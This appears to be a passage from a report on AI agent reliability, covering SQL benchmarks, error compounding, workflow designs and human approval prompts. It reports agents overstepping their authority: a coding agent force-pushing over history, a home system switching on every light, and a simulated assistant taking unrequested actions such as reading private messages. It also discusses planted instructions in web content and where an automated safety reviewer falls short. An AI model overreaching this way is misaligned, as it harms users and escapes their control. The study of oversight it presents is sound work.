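Database queries allow the most freedom, because a model can combine tables and conditions in countless ways. Testers usually run the model's query and a human-written reference query, then compare the rows returned. On BIRD, a widely used test, data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% and GPT-5.5 about 72.8%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The leading system on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which has 547 questions about large company databases, scores 90.31%.

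These scores are less reliable than their precision suggests. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports that experts checked the questions and reference answers and found errors in 52.8% of a subset of BIRD and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0 questions. Because of these errors, a system can lose marks for a correct answer or gain them by making the same mistake as the reference.

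Newer tests suggest that a company should expect more wrong answers from a larger database. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) has 550 questions for databases of three sizes. Of the queries that ran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 87.4% right with about ten tables, 74.9% with about fifty and 68.7% with about 170. Many of the failures produced no error message. For example, if a hotel manager asked how many rooms are not occupied, the obvious query would leave out every room whose status is blank, because a blank value in SQL, the standard query language, is neither equal nor unequal to "occupied". The manager would see a believable number that is too low.

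*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 1,066 questions drawn from a company's real records. Nearly all of them depended on internal rules, such as how the company defines revenue. The best system answered 6.8% correctly when given only the question and the database's structure, and 15.9% when it also had the company's documents. On a sample of 212 questions, human experts given the key rules answered 84.0% correctly. Claude Code, the coding agent that had scored highest in the main test, answered only 20.3% correctly with the same help, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty.

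The tests used different models and scoring methods, so their figures can't be compared directly, and most of the models are at least one generation old. Even so, the results are a good reason to offer a short list of narrow commands and have programmers write the common queries in advance. A model that picks "rooms free on a given date" from a list can still get the date wrong, but it can't mishandle blank values, because the programmers have already written that part of the query.

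### Ten commands in a row

An error rate that is acceptable for one command can be too high for ten. A wedding organiser asks the hotel to move ten guests from Friday to Saturday, and the model writes one command per guest. If each command has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 95% accuracy, it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 99% chance that all ten are right, each command would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

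Errors are often not independent, and the answer then depends on how they fall.

| Accuracy of each command | All ten right, if no request ever has more than one error | All ten right, if errors are independent | All ten right, if errors always come ten at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

The wedding party belongs towards the right of the table. A model that takes "Saturday" to mean the 19th will probably move all ten guests to the 19th. At the same average accuracy, fewer organisers have wrong bookings than if the errors were independent, but those who do have ten of them.

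When commands build on one another, an early mistake can carry through to later ones. If the model reserves the wrong hall, it will then order catering for the wrong hall and send guests there. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with artificial tasks in which each tool returned a number and the next step depended on whether it was odd or even. In tasks of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made 57.2% of its calls correctly when it was given the right results for all the earlier steps, but only 17.9% when it had to work from its own results. Another small model lost a similar share. Part of the drop comes from the marking, because a run that had gone wrong could almost never produce the expected number again. When calls were instead judged by whether they followed properly from the number the model had, accuracy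 after an error fell by only 15% for one model and 32% for the other. Stronger models made few mistakes on these tasks, and one made none in 298 calls.

Carrying an error forward increases the damage but doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, since the run has already failed at the first mistake. That chance drops because accuracy can decline as a task gets longer. Even with correct earlier results, Llama 3.1 8B went from 70% accuracy on single calls to 54% in tasks of eight calls. An accuracy figure measured on single requests is therefore too optimistic for a long task.

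Checks between steps can keep some errors from spreading. If software rejects a badly formed command, the model can try again. But a well-formed command with the wrong meaning runs without an error message, and later steps build on it. The hotel can also treat the ten changes as one transaction, so the reservation system saves all of them or none. This keeps one failed command from splitting the party between Friday and Saturday, but the system could still move everyone to the wrong Saturday.

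Kasnesis and colleagues saw the gap between short and long requests in a working house. With Claude Sonnet 5 handling every step, the system carried out 25 of 26 direct requests correctly, but only 15 of 20 that needed a schedule, a trigger or a new program. Three of those 20, though, ran into limits in the surrounding software. In one failure, the system was asked to turn on the living-room lights whenever the door opened. The house had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light in the building.

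The newest models still make mistakes often enough to matter over ten steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic reliability, found wrong answers in 2.24% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.85% for Claude Fable 5.2, less than half the rate of Fable 5.1. The test doesn't measure commands, but if the same rates applied to them and errors were independent, Astra would get ten commands in a row right about 80% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 55%.

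### Fixing the steps in advance

Two designs for jobs that take several steps fall between a single command and an agent. In a fixed workflow, code sets the order of the steps. In a plan-first design, the model writes the whole sequence itself but must finish writing it before reading any outside content, such as web pages or emails.

*Hybrid architectures* gives a shared inbox for supplier emails as an example of a fixed workflow. The model labels each message as an invoice, a delivery notice, a price change, an exception or something else, and ordinary code sends it to the right department. If the model's confidence score is too low, the message goes to a person. A hotel could sort guest emails the same way. The model may mislabel a complaint as a cancellation, but it cannot add or skip a step.

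In another version, the model proposes an action and code can veto it. The model might match a purchase order to a delivery, and the code then compares the supplier, item and quantity. The hotel should judge this check by how many wrong proposals get through. The guide warns that a check which passes 99% of proposals is only a delay, but if 99% of the proposals are right, a perfect check will pass 99% of them.

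The plan-first design suits requests that vary too much for one fixed sequence of commands. A guest might ask for a courtyard room on Saturday, a table for dinner and a taxi from the station. The model lists the three commands, and software runs them in order. Text from a restaurant's website can supply a value, such as an opening time, but cannot add a fourth command. This limits the harm from instructions that somebody has planted there, although the text can still supply a false opening time. The assistant that Barbu and colleagues built comes close to this design, since the model writes all its calls for a turn before any of them run. They acknowledge that this prevents the model from recovering from a wrong value by reading the result.

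Both designs give up some flexibility. A fixed workflow cannot handle kinds of requests that its programmers did not foresee. A plan-first system can combine existing commands in new ways, but it cannot change its plan in response to what it learns along the way. If the restaurant turns out to be closed and the plan doesn't include an alternative, the system stops and the guest has to ask again.

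Neither can carry out a request that fits no existing command. Suppose the guest writes, "My father uses a wheelchair. Will he manage the path from the car park?" In a well-designed workflow, the message falls under "something else" and goes to the front desk. A plan-first system should return an empty plan and say that it can't help. But models often match such requests to the nearest command they have. Barbu and colleagues found that some models treated questions about treatment or prognosis as requests for data and produced a chain of calls about the patient. Across 25 unsupported requests, the six models responded correctly 64% to 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote plans for 20% of the home-automation requests that the building could not support.

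Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, think this is too much to give up. Since no programmer can foresee every case, they would let agents choose the steps within limits set by a specification. It would list the tools, data and actions each agent may use and the points where a person must approve, and separate software would enforce it. Such an agent could look at photographs of the car park, measure the slope on a map and email the front desk. Luo and Leon-Garcia support the proposal with two worked examples and a prototype, not error rates. They also expect exact, repetitive work to stay in ordinary code, so that code would still handle the hotel's fees.

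The hotel can also track the share of messages that end up under "other", as *Hybrid architectures* advises, because a rising share means the categories no longer match what people want. If guests keep asking about wheelchairs, a programmer can add a command that looks up step-free routes.

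## Whether people catch errors when asked to approve

A typed command can pass every software check and still be wrong, so a person has to find the remaining mistakes. An approval prompt pauses the system until someone allows or refuses a proposed action, but it is a safeguard only if people refuse the bad proposals. In experiments published in 2026, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that people refuse, ranged from 14% to 76%.

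### Lessons from factories and flight decks

Long before generative AI, psychologists had reasons to expect that people would catch few errors. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which machines had taken over routine control and a human operator watched for faults. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that watching for rare faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it, although somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "allow" demands even less of them.

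She also saw a problem of competence. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether the machine is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, as when a guest approves a hotel that an agent chose from forty.

Unlike a control-room display, an approval prompt stops the work and requires an answer, so the half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly. But a prompt usually arrives while the user is busy with something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency, the tendency to check automation too little, and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention.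 A programmer using a coding agent is thinking about the program when a permission request interrupts.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated reviewer model replaces most of those prompts. Anthropic published its evidence for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

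In the main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

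Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Part of the decline may also come from a change in which testers remained, since people who click without reading may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

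Some features of the experiment favour the automated reviewer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read each prompt than someone who could lose a month of work. Anthropic also sells the product, and fewer interruptions let its agent do more work for each customer. The company did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. A catch rate means little without that figure, because a reviewer that refused everything would have a perfect catch rate but be useless.

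In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, which is the argument for putting binding limits into code.

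### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

In Anthropic's figures, the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 6 more commands than using the reviewer alone.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
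| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person, the reviewer, or both stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to the reviewer therefore raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but the person still had to answer every prompt.

The gain is smaller than the testers' own catch rate would suggest. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 16, but they refused 6. Presumably the commands that the model missed tended to look harmless to people as well.

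The 89.6% figure also depends on the reviewer and the person each being able to stop a command alone. If the reviewer only flagged suspicious commands for a person to decide on, and people judged them just as the testers did, the system would stop only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13.0%. That estimate is too low, because the person would see far fewer prompts and would know that each one had looked suspicious. Still, even an excellent reviewer stops few commands if an inattentive person can overrule it.

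When Claude Code blocks an action in auto mode, the agent normally looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Most actions in auto mode go ahead without a person checking them first, so Claude Code works mainly as an unsupervised agent. Even so, it probably stops more dangerous commands than it did when its human supervisors approved nearly everything.

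### How the reviewer decides, and what it misses

An earlier engineering article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the mechanism. The reviewer does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can inspect and undo later. All other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model does a slower check, reasoning about the action before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision.

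In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, that version wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. The set is small, but it consists of mistakes an agent made while trying to help, which may be harder to recognise than commands chosen because they are clearly dangerous.

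In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the project's stored history, and the reviewer treats the vague request as permission. The mistake is understandable, and a person could make it too, but the user knows what the request meant.

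When real dangers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At these rates the reviewer would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who had to rule on every block would see five false alarms for each real danger and might soon start approving them all. This is a good reason to send blocked actions back to the agent before asking a person.

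The case for the reviewer depends on few people reading every prompt carefully. Anthropic did not claim that the reviewer is better than a careful person. Its article called switching to the reviewer "arguably a regression" for somebody who does read every prompt, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What happens in real sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 of every 100 proposed actions were fine, so this figure alone doesn't show that people miss errors. More tellingly, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They do object when a prompt concerns something they care about, although they reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety.

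Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

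A long run of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the work and stepping in may suit them better than answering prompts, although an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action.

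Anthropic also compared the two settings in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. At a severity of 7 or more out of 10, which covers damage such as deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

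This comparison supports the tester experiment and fills a gap in it, because these people were working on their own projects. But it isn't enough evidence on its own. Users chose their own settings, and someone about to change a live database may prefer to approve each step. The manual sessions would then have had more chances for serious harm, regardless of who was checking. The auto group could also include more sessions that ended harmlessly, if the safety systems flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something dangerous. And because every session in the comparison was already suspicious, the 6.3% figure doesn't measure how often manual approval goes wrong in general.

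### Seven things nobody asked for

Programmers are not typical users, and shell commands are harder to read than most requests for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States with no professional software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands.

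The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised, whether or not they did harm. They included buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions in advance. It let eight go ahead and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

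| | Approve every action | Model sorts, person decides | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Time spent on decisions and rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The middle column shows what can happen when a good reviewer can flag problems but not block them. The model flagged every case of overreach, and the participants then approved nearly half of them. There is also no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter, since those who saw 10 refused slightly less often than those who saw 18. But both groups saw so few prompts that fatigue had little time to set in.

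The standing rules blocked the least overreach, which Yan had not expected. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the middle group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81.4%). The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which made up about nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

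Private data is the clearest case. None of that day's tasks required the assistant to read any, so "never" would have blocked both attempts without disrupting any of them. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was understandable, since participants were writing a general rule without knowing what the tasks would be.

This group approved 67% of the overreach that reached them as prompts, against 40% in the group that decided everything, and this difference is harder to explain. Perhaps people who wrote rules assume that any prompt that still reaches them must be reasonable, but the experiment can't test that. The group was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some of its members separately after the main round, though the participants from the original random assignment showed a similar pattern.

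### Unrequested but welcome

An approval counts as a failure in these figures whenever the action went beyond the task, even if the participant welcomed it. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and most of them probably thought it was a good idea. Only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling, which could alert burglars to an empty home.

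Excluding the airport call, the group asked to approve every action blocked 67.6% of the remaining overreach, and the group with the sorting model blocked 60.2%. People may also have wanted some of the other actions they approved, since about a third of the first group accepted the $12 travel insurance and, more surprisingly, let the assistant read their private messages.

However, some approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, participants said what they would want an assistant to do in similar situations. In the group with standing rules, 56 of the prompts concerned an action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have approved without thinking. Yan did not ask for their reasons.

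### Why the catch rates differ so much

Yan's participants refused bad proposals at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, even though the testers faced far more dangerous ones. A third experiment helps explain the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions with email, documents and purchases. Half of the proposals broke a restriction the user had set.

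| | How many proposals were bad | The person's main job | What the prompt showed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | Coding | A command | 13.6% |
| **Yan, every action** | 7 of 18 | Supervising the assistant | A plain description, with the amount or recipient | 59.6% |
| **Hossain, ordinary prompt** | 6 of 12 | Reviewing actions | A short description | 45.0% |
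| **Hossain, fullest prompt** | 6 of 12 | Reviewing actions | The user's restriction, the exact action and the steps behind it | 75.8% |

People are probably much more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, a familiar problem in tasks that require vigilance. A tester who has approved thirty harmless commands will expect the next one to be harmless too. Yan's participants saw an unrequested action in more than a third of their prompts, so they had good reason to keep reading.

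The instructions mattered as well. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if they were supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their coding. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under this kind of divided attention.

The proposals also differed in how easy they were to understand. Anybody can judge "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", while a dangerous shell command may differ from a safe one by a few characters. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the catch rate rose from 45.0% to 75.8% when only the prompt changed and the mix of good and bad proposals stayed the same. Each version had only 20 participants and the researchers call their analysis exploratory, but the difference is large. It suggests that people miss many bad proposals because the prompt lacks the information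 they need to recognise them.

Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the most detailed one, while Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each action. Somebody who spent 33 seconds on each of 50 prompts would need nearly half an hour for approvals. The volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions when they had more to read (85.8%, compared with 91.7%).

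Since the experiments differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each cause contributes. None of them matches the situation of the hotel guest, who sees a single prompt in plain language, has real money at stake and is usually shown a correct booking. The clear wording and the money at stake should help guests catch errors, though they should also miss more because errors are rare. A hotel that wants to know how often its guests catch errors will have to measure it.

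### Confident and wrong

People are poor judges of how well they check an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people completing programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the fault in front of them. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who had argued for agents against Shneiderman in 1997.

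In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand, some people said they knew when they had stopped checking and didn't mind, because the task was unimportant. Others realised only when something went visibly wrong. One said an AI's reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Bainbridge advised engineers in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a wrong booking with a plausible price is hard to notice.

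Other experiments found the same gap between feeling and performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that had let through 60% of the overreach. A company that asks users whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about how often they catch errors. Planting known errors and counting the refusals, as Anthropic's vendor did, is a much better test.

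### When the person is the weaker judge

Approval is one form of a more general arrangement in which an AI system proposes and a person has the final say. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

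They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). A company that cared only about the measured result would, on average, have done better using just the stronger of the two.

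The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds in pictures** | 73% | 81% | 90% |

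Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell a good correction from a bad one either. These results are quantitative evidence of the impossible task that Bainbridge described.

The finding doesn't apply to every approval prompt. In the review task, a person could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A person who can only add refusals to an automated reviewer's cannot lower the catch rate, although each mistaken refusal stops a useful action. But the catch rate can fall if the person can overrule a block, as in Yan's middle group. Most of the experiments also asked people to choose among fixed options, such as "fake" or "genuine". Tasks in which people created something showed a small gain from working together, but that gain could be due to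 chance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) raised a serious objection to this conclusion in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. Studies with feedback tended to show a gain from combining people and AI (g = 0.12), while those without it tended to show a loss (g = −0.17). The evidence is tentative because neither figure was clearly different from zero and none of the studies had varied the feedback to test its effect.

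If Berger and colleagues are right, approval prompts provide poor conditions for learning. The person who clicks can't tell a safe approval from a risky one that happened to cause no harm. A hotel guest who confirms the wrong Saturday finds out on arrival, but the damage from other wrong approvals may appear weeks later, when nobody remembers the prompt.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative models in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find and read the studies, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. By October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes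 from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 result, so it isn't evidence that the shortfall has grown.

The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Approval prompts usually ask a person to repeat a judgement that software has already made. A better way to divide the checks on the bank's payment to Sam would be for an automated reviewer to compare it with thousands of known frauds, which it can do as reliably for the fiftieth payment as for the first. The customer would then only have to say which Sam should get the money.

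## When to ask the user and what to show

Even a simple question, such as which Sam to pay, takes up a customer's time, and a customer who gets many questions may stop reading them. A designer therefore has to decide which actions justify a question, when to ask it during a task, and what to show on the screen.

### Act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to decide when to ask the user. He was responding to the debate between direct manipulation and agents, and wanted to combine the two. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting from it. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

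Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then:

expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected value of asking and of waiting. Suppose the values are as follows (the numbers are illustrative, not Horvitz's):

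| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ask** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Wait** | 0.5 | 1 |

Waiting when the user wants an appointment still scores 0.5, because the user can open the calendar by hand. With these values, waiting is best when p is below 20%, asking is best between 20% and 90%, and acting is best above 90%. If the user is busy and a question scores only 0.7, asking is best only between 60% and 70%.

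Horvitz also thought that a program should do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not find a specific time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a hotel's assistant that can't tell which of two Saturdays a user means could show the rooms free on both.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's method doesn't account for the harm done when a user doesn't answer in time. If the last courtyard room may sell before the user reads the question, the agent might do better to book it at a refundable rate. The method also considers each decision separately. An assistant described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) used the method to decide when to offer suggestions, and it sometimes offered too many at once because each looked worthwhile on its own.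 Its developers then limited it to one suggestion per minute.

### What a prompt is worth

LookOut had to infer whether the user wanted help at all. A guest who has asked an agent to book a room clearly wants help, so the uncertainty is about whether this particular booking is right. Horvitz's equations also have no separate term for a user approving a mistake, and they need one because people approve many bad proposals.

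Let p now be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c the catch rate and k the cost of interrupting the user. Without a prompt, the expected loss is pL. With a prompt, it is p(1 − c)L, plus the interruption. The prompt is therefore worth showing when:

p × c × L > k

Suppose 1% of an agent's bookings are wrong, a wrong booking costs $500, and a prompt takes $0.50 worth of the user's time and attention. Anthropic's testers had a 17% catch rate early in a session. At that rate, a prompt saves 0.01 × 0.17 × $500 = $0.85 in expected losses, so it is worth showing. After 50 or more prompts, their catch rate was 5%, at which a prompt saves $0.25 and isn't worth showing.

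With these numbers, a prompt is worth showing only if the catch rate is above 10%. Unnecessary prompts can also make the necessary ones less effective. If a run of trivial questions lowers the catch rate for a later $500 booking from 17% to 5%, the expected loss on that booking rises by 60 cents. To address this, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of questions per session. Its measure of user effort also rises when a question is hard to read or the answer is unlikely to help.

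People sometimes refuse good actions too. If they refuse a share f of them, and each mistaken refusal costs B, the rule becomes:

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × B

At the 17% catch rate, the prompt produced an average net gain of 35 cents per booking. Suppose the guest wrongly refuses 3% of good bookings, and each refusal costs $10 because the agent has to search again. This reduces the gain by about 30 cents, to 5 cents. At 4%, the prompt produces a net loss. Small rates of mistaken refusal matter because good bookings outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

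The 50 cents combines several costs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the delay to the task, the interruption and the time spent answering, and compares them with the cost of letting the agent search for the answer itself. The agent might find out which Saturday the guest means by checking the guest's calendar instead of asking. But *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also counts privacy as a cost, and the guest may prefer answering a question to having the agent read the calendar.

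A company can estimate error rates and catch rates from its own tests. Losses are harder to estimate, since nobody can say exactly how much harm comes from sending a private email to the wrong person. But a rough estimate is often enough to tell which actions need a prompt.

### When a mistake can be undone

The loss in the rule should be what remains after the user corrects what they can. If the room is refundable, cancelling it might take only $5 worth of the guest's time, provided the guest notices the mistake before the deadline. Suppose guests notice 90% of mistakes in time and lose $500 on each of the others. The average loss is then 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $500 = $54.50. At a 17% catch rate, a prompt would save only 9 cents, so the agent should book without asking.

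That conclusion depends on guests noticing mistakes in time. If they noticed fewer than about 42% of them, the 50-cent prompt would be worth showing even for a refundable room. An agent that books without asking should therefore tell the guest at once what it booked and when free cancellation ends.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions and logs them. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. It waits for approval before doing anything irreversible, expensive or otherwise high-risk. A user who isn't looking at the screen will miss the 30-second window to cancel a medium-risk action.

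The guide also suggests that software could learn where to set the thresholds, for example by no longer asking a user who always approves web searches. This is probably fine for searches but would be dangerous for payments, since a long run of approvals may only mean that the user has stopped reading the requests.

Some actions are easy to reverse on the user's own computer but still have lasting effects elsewhere. Deleting a sent email from the outbox doesn't remove the recipient's copy. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore consider how directly an agent's actions affect live services, other people and physical things, as well as how much authority the agent has. Sorting actions by both reversibility and outside effect gives a more useful guide for the hotel:

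| | Affects only the user's own files | Affects somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | Saving a shortlist of hotels. *Go ahead and keep a record.* | Booking a refundable room. *Go ahead, then tell the guest the deadline.* |
| **Hard to reverse** | Deleting the only copy of a receipt. *Make a copy first, or ask.* | Paying for a non-refundable room, or emailing a passport scan. *Ask.* |

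The name of an action is often not enough to place it in the table. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. Before a command runs that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, the automated reviewer in Claude Code is told whether there are any. It also checks whether code that an agent is trying to upload would go somewhere private or public. A hotel cancellation needs a similar check, because the guest can reverse it if the hotel still has plenty of rooms, but perhaps not if somebody is waiting for the last one.

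The product's designer should do most of this sorting because, in Yan's experiment, users' own standing rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval did. A payment limit reduces the possible loss without requiring anyone's attention.

### Checking during a long task

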